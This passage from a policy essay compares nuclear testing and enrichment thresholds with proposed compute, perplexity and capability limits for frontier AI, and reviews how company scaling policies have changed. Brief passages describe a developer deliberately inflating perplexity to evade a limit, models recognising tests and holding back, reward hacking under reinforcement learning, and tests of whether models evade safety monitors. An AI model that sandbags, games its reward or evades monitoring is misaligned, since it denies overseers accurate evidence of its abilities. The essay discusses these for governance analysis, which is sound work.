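Moratoriums and domestic politics explain the full test ban better than either partial treaty does. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989 and set off a popular movement in Kazakhstan, which closed the main test site in 1991. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990. Congress temporarily halted American tests in 1992, and President Clinton extended the halt the next year, as Truthdig's *The De Facto Nuclear Test Ban Is Under Threat* recounts. Non-nuclear states also had leverage through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They agreed in 1995 to extend it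 indefinitely, and the European Leadership Network (2025) notes that this was explicitly tied to a commitment to negotiate a test ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the ban in 1996 by 158 votes to three.

The parties went straight from a 150-kiloton limit, which few people could defend, to zero, without first lowering it to 100 or 50. FAS was therefore right that the threshold had no obvious successor, but it wrongly expected the threshold to prevent a total ban.

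The 1996 treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States, have refused. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* describes India's objection that no treaty should depend on the signature of a state that rejects it. Even so, after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, only North Korea tested openly up to 2025. States have held back partly for fear of starting a new round of tests, and partly because established nuclear powers, with data from more than 2,000 earlier explosions, have less to learn from testing than a newcomer.

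The restraint on testing has become less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023 (Vieluf 2025, *Nuclear norms under pressure*). In late October 2025, the United States announced that it would resume testing and the next day cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, according to InDepthNews. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* warns that American tests would almost certainly prompt other countries to test, and that the threshold would be hard to restore.

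A ban on nuclear tests of any yield removes the need to estimate yield, but very small explosions remain difficult to detect and identify. The United States has accused China of conducting a small test in June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity to muffle the seismic waves. China called the allegation "outright lies", in a reply quoted by the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

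### Why 20 per cent is most of the way to 90

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment removes uranium-238 until the share of uranium-235 is high enough. Engineers measure the effort as separative work. If a plant turns an amount *F* of feed into *P* of product and *W* of waste, the work is

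*P* × *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* × *V*(*x*w) − *F* × *V*(*x*f), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)],

where each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the product, waste or feed. The table below applies this formula to a plant that makes 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste.

| Enrichment | Why it matters | Uranium still to process | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
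| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | Cap in the 2015 nuclear deal | 27 kg | 64% |
| 5% | Upper end of ordinary power-reactor fuel | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | Official start of "highly enriched" uranium | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | Highest level Iran has declared | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | Usual benchmark for weapons | 1 kg | 100% |

Most of the work comes early because the plant starts with so much material to process. By 20 per cent enrichment, it has discarded about 98 per cent of the original uranium. The first three percentage points take nearly two-thirds of the work, while the step from 20 to 60 per cent takes only about 8 per cent, even though it looks like the largest in the table. The effort and time between evenly spaced percentage thresholds would therefore vary widely. Evenly spaced thresholds on AI test scores could have the same problem if the last few points were much easier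 to gain than the first.

The enrichment levels are partly conventions. The line at 20 per cent has a practical basis, because a bomb made from less enriched uranium would be impractically large. Some research reactors also use fuel just below that level. The 3.67 per cent level has no special physical meaning, and 90 per cent is not a strict minimum for a weapon, since the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched to about 80 per cent on average. There was no established international line at 60 per cent until Iran began producing uranium enriched to that level.

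### Iran below Israel's red line

Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent in February 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The UN Security Council imposed further sanctions in June, and the United States and the European Union later restricted Iran's oil exports. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy but did not stop the enrichment.

In September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one weapon after further enrichment. Analysts commonly put that amount at about 240 to 250 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Iran kept producing gas enriched to 20 per cent, but converted some of it to an oxide powder for reactor fuel. By November 2013, it had made more than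 400 kg of the gas and still held slightly under 200 kg in that form.

Iran's stock stayed below the line for 14 months, until an interim agreement stopped enrichment above 5 per cent. The stock was just below the line, which suggests that Iran took the threat seriously. But Iran had begun the conversion months before the speech, so its stated need for reactor fuel could also explain its restraint, as could the sanctions and the election in 2013 of a president who wanted a deal. The line was also incomplete in Altman's sense, because it didn't limit the number of centrifuges and Iran could turn the oxide back into gas, though that would have taken time and inspectors might have noticed.

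### The 2015 cap and the steps beyond it

The nuclear deal of July 2015 limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent for 15 years in return for relief from sanctions. It also limited centrifuges and capped the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb. Under the table's assumptions, obtaining that amount would require about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, more than three times the permitted stock. US officials estimated that, under the combined limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which left time to detect a breach and respond.

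The cap held for three and a half years after the deal took effect in January 2016. Inspections and sanctions relief both gave Iran reasons to comply. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, but Iran stayed under the cap for another 14 months while it waited for European governments to make up some of the loss. It then raised enrichment above the cap in steps.

| Date | Iran's step | Main response |
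|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed 3.67% and stayed near 4.5% | More US sanctions; France, Germany and Britain opened the deal's dispute process in January 2020 |
| January 2021 | Resumed enrichment to 20% | European condemnation, then talks from April on reviving the deal |
| April 2021 | Began enrichment to 60% | Further condemnation, while talks continued |
| June 2025 | Held a large stock of 60% uranium, with no known production at 90% | Israeli strikes from 13 June and US strikes on 22 June |

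Iran kept enrichment below 5 per cent for 18 months after breaking the cap, then went to 20 and 60 per cent within about three months. No state openly took military action in response to any of these steps. The pattern resembles salami tactics, but Iran described its steps as reversible retaliation, and the timing partly supports this. The move to 20 per cent followed the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and the move to 60 per cent came days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for both. Sabotage may have been a covert response to Iran's programme, but it also gave Iran a reason to take the next step.

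In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks. Response lag, the time from a crossing to an effective response, could easily be longer, so a threshold at 90 per cent gave little protection even if Iran respected it. In early 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent but no stock at that level. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations, and other governments let the incident pass.

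Iran is not known to have enriched uranium to 90 per cent. It may have stopped short because it feared attack, because it had decided not to build a bomb, or because enriching to 60 per cent already gave it most of the bargaining power. It had apparently still not crossed this last threshold when the strikes came. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had grown from about 275 kg in February 2025 to about 409 kg in May, and on 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel said that Iran was moving towards a weapon, while US intelligence had assessed in March that it was not building one.

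An attack had also become easier and less risky for Israel, because its strikes in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences and the war in Lebanon had weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. In the earlier inequality, *C*, the cost of responding, had fallen while the accumulated harm had risen. These changes explain the timing better than any enrichment percentage does. Iran therefore could not have used the established thresholds to predict exactly when an attack would come.

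The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew how to monitor. In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain began the process that restored UN sanctions the following month. But by November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

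EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the last estimate of the 60 per cent stockpile, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the strikes started. By the IAEA's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded in November that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Until it does, they may not know whether Iran has crossed the 90 per cent threshold, apparently the only one on the scale that it had not already crossed.

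## What AI thresholds could measure, and how far apart they must be

Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample in a unit that every government accepts, but AI developers have no such unit for capability. A threshold could apply to the computation that goes into a model, how well the model predicts text, how it scores on tests of dangerous skills, or how much AI research it does. These measures become available at different times, and a developer could get around a limit on each in a different way.

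| Measure | What it captures | When the figure is available | Who can check it | How a developer could evade a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic that goes into a model | Before training | Anyone with access to the data centre and its records | Use better algorithms, or leave some computation out of the count |
| Perplexity | Prediction of unseen text | During training | The developer, or an auditor with the model and a suitable text | Worsen the score on purpose, or improve the model by other means |
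| Dangerous-capability tests | Skill at particular harmful tasks | After at least some training | Outside testers with access to the model | Make little effort to bring out the model's best performance |
| AI's share of AI research | How far AI has taken over its own improvement | As the work goes on | Mostly people inside the company | Relabel tasks, or keep humans nominally in charge |

### Training compute and the figures in law

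Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can calculate this in advance, so a compute limit can stop a model before anyone builds it.

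Lawmakers have used compute mainly to decide which models a law covers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer that crosses California's threshold therefore takes on duties but does not have to stop training. One proposed treaty would go further and set two compute limits on training itself.

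California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, set in SB 53, already misses many leading models. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes later stages of training, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

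A lower threshold covers more companies. The technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A lower threshold might also become outdated quickly. If developers needed a third as much compute each year for the same result, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress.

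Compliance is also harder to check at lower thresholds, because a developer can reach them with fewer chips, which are much easier to hide. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can sustain in training, a developer would need to run about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 2,900 to reach 10²⁵ in the same time.

### How perplexity works

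Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in November as a measure that rival companies could share (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction should be a good guide to AI progress in general.

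Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The next step is to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

(1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53.

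This average is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 4.6, so the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. A better model might give the same three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, for a log-perplexity of 0.84 and a perplexity of 2.3.

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table converts the main published figures into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token.

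| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What happened, or what Pachocki expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models began solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Start of the range where he expects new capabilities |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | End of that range |

The numerical changes are small, but each drop came with new skills. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He admits that he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and then on successive ones,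 but has not said where the first should be.

His forecast extrapolates from a pattern that people noticed in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Negotiators could therefore measure the loss precisely without knowing how dangerous a model at that level would be. Pachocki's range includes 0.693, where the typical probability is one half, but this value has no deeper meaning that would make it a natural focal point, because it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens.

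Nobody knows how low the loss can go either, and equal reductions may become harder as models approach the minimum. If the minimum were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.72 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, and a further drop to 0.68 would remove a third of what was left. Evenly spaced values of loss, like evenly spaced percentages of uranium-235, need not represent equal amounts of work.

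The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, since recent models train more heavily on code.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code.

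Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

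The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all lie between 0.902 and 0.904. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit has to ensure that no model it allows is very capable. Kaplan concluded that a higher loss does not ensure this, although a low loss usually guarantees some minimum of ability.

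Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the scores itself, but other evidence supports Kaplan. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase observes. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in Epoch's capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Negotiators who tracked only the loss would have missed the acceleration.

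A limit on loss could also change how companies build models. Kaplan warned that they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). A model rewarded for good results can learn to exploit flaws in how its developer measures success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's reply that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

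Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave untouched. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. He fitted an equation of the form

capability score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date.

The coefficient *c* is the rate at which scores rise when perplexity stays the same. It was 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent range 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov also measured perplexity on web text and other material and got much the same result, which somewhat eases the concern about OpenAI's reliance on code.

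Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to closed models, especially if a cap left post-training and extra computation during use as the only ways to improve them. Kaplan's figures give further reason for doubt. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the score rose by 22 points in 11 months at constant loss. That is about 24 points a year, more than the 16.6 that Ivanov cites for Epoch's overall frontier trend. The two indices may not match exactly, and the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning may have produced a one-off gain. Still, a cap on loss might have done little to slow progress in that period.

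### Comparing companies and catching manipulation

Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of Pachocki's proposal. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 320. Their average losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Dividing by characters instead gives both a loss of 0.20. OpenAI employees replied that this kind of adjustment would be easy, and Ivanov made one for his 19 models.

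Each company also tests its models on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the published curves but not their heights. A third party could fairly easily assemble a common test text, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Leaks would be less of a problem than with ordinary benchmarks, because training on the test text would make a model look more capable, which a company near a limit wants to avoid.

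However, a developer can easily make a model look worse than it is. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity on ordinary English text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a milder version might be enough. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and a certain symbol makes up one token in 500. The developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in ten trillion. Each appearance then adds about 30 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.06, to 0.76. The model would seem two 0.03 steps less advanced than it is, while remaining almost as useful.

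Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to run extra training to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might change its tokens for good technical reasons, or train its models to predict several tokens at once instead of the next one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party administers it, because they expect people to notice gross manipulation and improve the rule. Davidmanheim also thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but he considers any limit on pretraining alone insufficient.

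### Dangerous skills and AI's share of research

Testers can measure dangerous skills more directly, for instance by asking a model to break into a simulated computer network. The results concern the harm that governments fear, and they reflect post-training as well as pretraining. However, a test can reveal a skill only after the model has it, and testers look only for skills they have thought of. A model that fails may still have the skill, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make failures even harder to interpret.

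Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with a combination of measures: a general capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. A combination is harder to evade, because a company that deliberately worsens its perplexity would still have to explain a high capability score. But it also gives negotiators several scales to set thresholds on. The Bologna experiment showed how groups can fail when several targets look equally good.

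AI's share of research is the measure closest to the possible natural gap at which AI takes over its own improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing that transition as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor would build the next.

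A percentage on this spectrum can be misleading. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work that researchers used to do, takes almost no time over it, and leaves the rest to humans at their old speed. Research then runs

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. A share of 50 per cent doubles the speed, 90 per cent makes research ten times as fast, and 99 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast. Real research is less tidy, because experiments take time and people can work on several tasks at once. But the formula shows why a threshold at 90 per cent could leave very little time before the next one, even if the first 90 percentage points had taken years.

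Companies would also have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while humans still choose every experiment, so counting lines of code would give a much higher share than counting decisions. A company near a limit could have employees formally approve decisions that a model had effectively made. Evaluators would need roughly the same access as employees to notice this, and would still have to judge how much the approval mattered.

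### The distance between thresholds

A threshold gives others a chance to limit the damage only if they can respond before the developer reaches the next one. Let *v* be the speed at which the measure changes, *T* the response lag and *d* the distance between thresholds. After passing one threshold, the developer reaches the next in a time of *d*/*v*. The response therefore comes soon enough only if

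*d* > *vT*.

In the earlier inequality *mG*/*n* ≤ *L*, *m* is the number of thresholds a developer could pass before anyone responded. Wide enough spacing keeps *m* at one, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, because the gain from a single step may still exceed the penalty.

OpenAI's data give a rough value for *v*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's pretraining losses. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

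Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes three months to detect a crossing, decide what to do and act. At the recent speed, the loss falls in that time by

0.156 × 0.25 = 0.039.

Thresholds closer together than about 0.04 would therefore fail, since the developer would pass the next one before anyone responded to the last. The range from 0.76 to 0.68 is 0.08 wide, so it has room for about two thresholds, at about 0.72 and 0.68. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the lag.

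| Response lag | Minimum spacing at the recent speed | Steps that fit between 0.76 and 0.68 | Steps that fit at the earlier speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.013 | 6 | 43 |
| 3 months | 0.039 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 months | 0.078 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 months | 0.156 | 0 | 3 |

The number of steps is the time needed to cross the whole range divided by the response lag. At the recent pace, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months, so a response that took a year would come too late for any threshold inside the range. Iran's last step raised the same problem, because Iran could have gone from 60 to 90 per cent enrichment in a week or two.

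The table also shows the danger of relying on past speeds. Negotiators who had used the 2025 rate and a three-month lag might have set thresholds about 0.006 apart. After the acceleration, a developer could have passed seven of them before the first response. To avoid this, negotiators could plan for the fastest plausible speed, or agree in advance to widen the spacing if progress accelerates.

The lag may be longer than three months. METR dates the acceleration to February 2026, but outsiders didn't see OpenAI's figures until 22 November, about nine months later. At the recent speed, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than the entire range in the table. Regular reporting to an outside body would shorten detection to days, because developers can measure loss while a model is training. Decisions and enforcement would then make up most of the lag.

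The higher speed might not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 to about 0.76 in roughly four years, an average of about 0.06 a year. At that average speed, a three-month lag would leave room for five steps instead of two.

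Capability may also have risen more steadily than the loss suggests. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found no matching break in two capability indices. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, spacing thresholds by loss could make the gaps wider than necessary in 2026, although it would have made them too narrow when reinforcement learning raised capability at almost constant loss.

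The spacing must also exceed measurement error, or honest developers will face accusations like those over the 150-kiloton limit. If the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5, a test on 10,000 tokens has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.03, almost as large as the spacing in the example. A million tokens would reduce the margin to about ±0.003. Auditors could reduce this error far more easily than seismologists could reduce theirs, but adding tokens would not correct a bias in the text.

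Slowing progress has the same effect on the rule as shortening the lag, but a delay at one stage may not slow the whole process much. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. Lifland estimates that such a delay, if research continues, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By the same modelling, full automation of AI research would come about two months later if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve the next. Both estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the speed of research matters more than the date of any one training run.

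### Sudden jumps

The spacing rule assumes steady progress, and no spacing would be wide enough for a sudden jump in capability that was large enough. If one advance moved a model past three thresholds at once, even an immediate response would come after all three. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as such a jump, with six months or more of normal progress in two months. Wider spacing would have been enough for that jump, but negotiators cannot know how large the next one will be.

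Jumps in loss are easier to prevent than jumps from post-training. Loss falls gradually during a training run, so a developer who monitors it can stop at a threshold. A new post-training method can raise a finished model's capability without changing its pretraining loss, which makes the jump harder to catch.

A limit can also create a jump when it is lifted. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep improving their algorithms under a perplexity cap, producing an overhang. Suppose developers stop at 0.72 for a year while their methods improve at half the recent rate. When they resume, their next training run could reach about 0.64, passing the threshold at 0.68. The longer a threshold holds while research continues, the wider the gap to the next one needs to be.

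## What must be shown before the next threshold is passed

Graduated limits need gating conditions, which specify what a developer or state must show before it may pass each threshold. Without them, a threshold is either a permanent ban or a limit that moves whenever a developer asks. A condition can require evidence, for example that people can still monitor what a model does, or just a waiting period. AI companies have set conditions for themselves since 2023, and in late 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed some for the whole industry.

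### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one such procedure. It covers three kinds of ability: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

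Before a major release, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks the results against scores it set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better techniques could bring out more later. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study.

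If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The committee recommends whether to go ahead, and the company's leaders make the final decision, with a board committee overseeing them. The safeguards must be ready before release at the High threshold, and during development at the Critical threshold.

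The company that wants to release the model therefore also tests it and judges the results, and brings in outsiders mainly when it thinks a case warrants them. Anthropic gave an outside group, METR, more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), sharing a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

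Even an independent reviewer can fail if a company may keep trying. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw one time in ten. A company that submits the same flawed model five times, to reviews that are independent of each other, gets it approved with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

A gate therefore needs a rule that the company must find and fix the cause of a failure before it can apply again.

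### How the companies changed their own thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) published its first framework that December and called it "a living document". Both companies have since revised their rules.

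| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split its threshold for AI research into automating entry-level work and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | The same |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped the "low" and "medium" levels | They played no part in its practical work |
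| April 2025 | OpenAI | Kept self-improvement as a category with thresholds, but moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to a research list | It did not yet understand the latter risks well enough |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list | It could not study them fully without classified information |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion | It did not meet the definition of severe harm |
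| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause | Thresholds were ambiguous, and rivals would carry on |

If the companies were learning, their thresholds would become more precise, and their reasons for changing them would concern measurement or risk. Several changes fit this description. Anthropic's split, for instance, separates a model that does junior researchers' work from one that transforms the speed of the whole field. If the commitments were eroding, the consequences would become weaker, especially as models came close to a threshold, and the record contains examples of this too.

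According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Its 2025 framework allows release above the High threshold if the safeguards are good enough. The two rules are not directly comparable, because the old one referred to risk and the new one starts from capability. But OpenAI dropped the medium-risk limit in April 2025, and by June its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

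The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. The least careful developer could still weaken safeguards at any company with such a clause, though not to its own level.

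Anthropic dropped its pause rule partly because of competition. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports, and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In terms of the earlier inequality, a company that binds only itself has no partner's cooperation to lose by breaking the rule. It risks only its reputation, which may matter less as the commercial gain grows.

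The company's other reason was that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Later events support this. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

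METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. If they had crossed it, nearly four months passed before Anthropic's announcement. A rule that stops all work at such an unclear threshold could punish an honest company or let a dangerous model pass, much as the 150-kiloton limit led to false accusations.

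So the companies mostly got better at describing dangerous abilities, while their promises about what to do at a threshold became weaker. Frequent revision also makes those promises harder for rivals to rely on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between then and July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons.

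### A model close to the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

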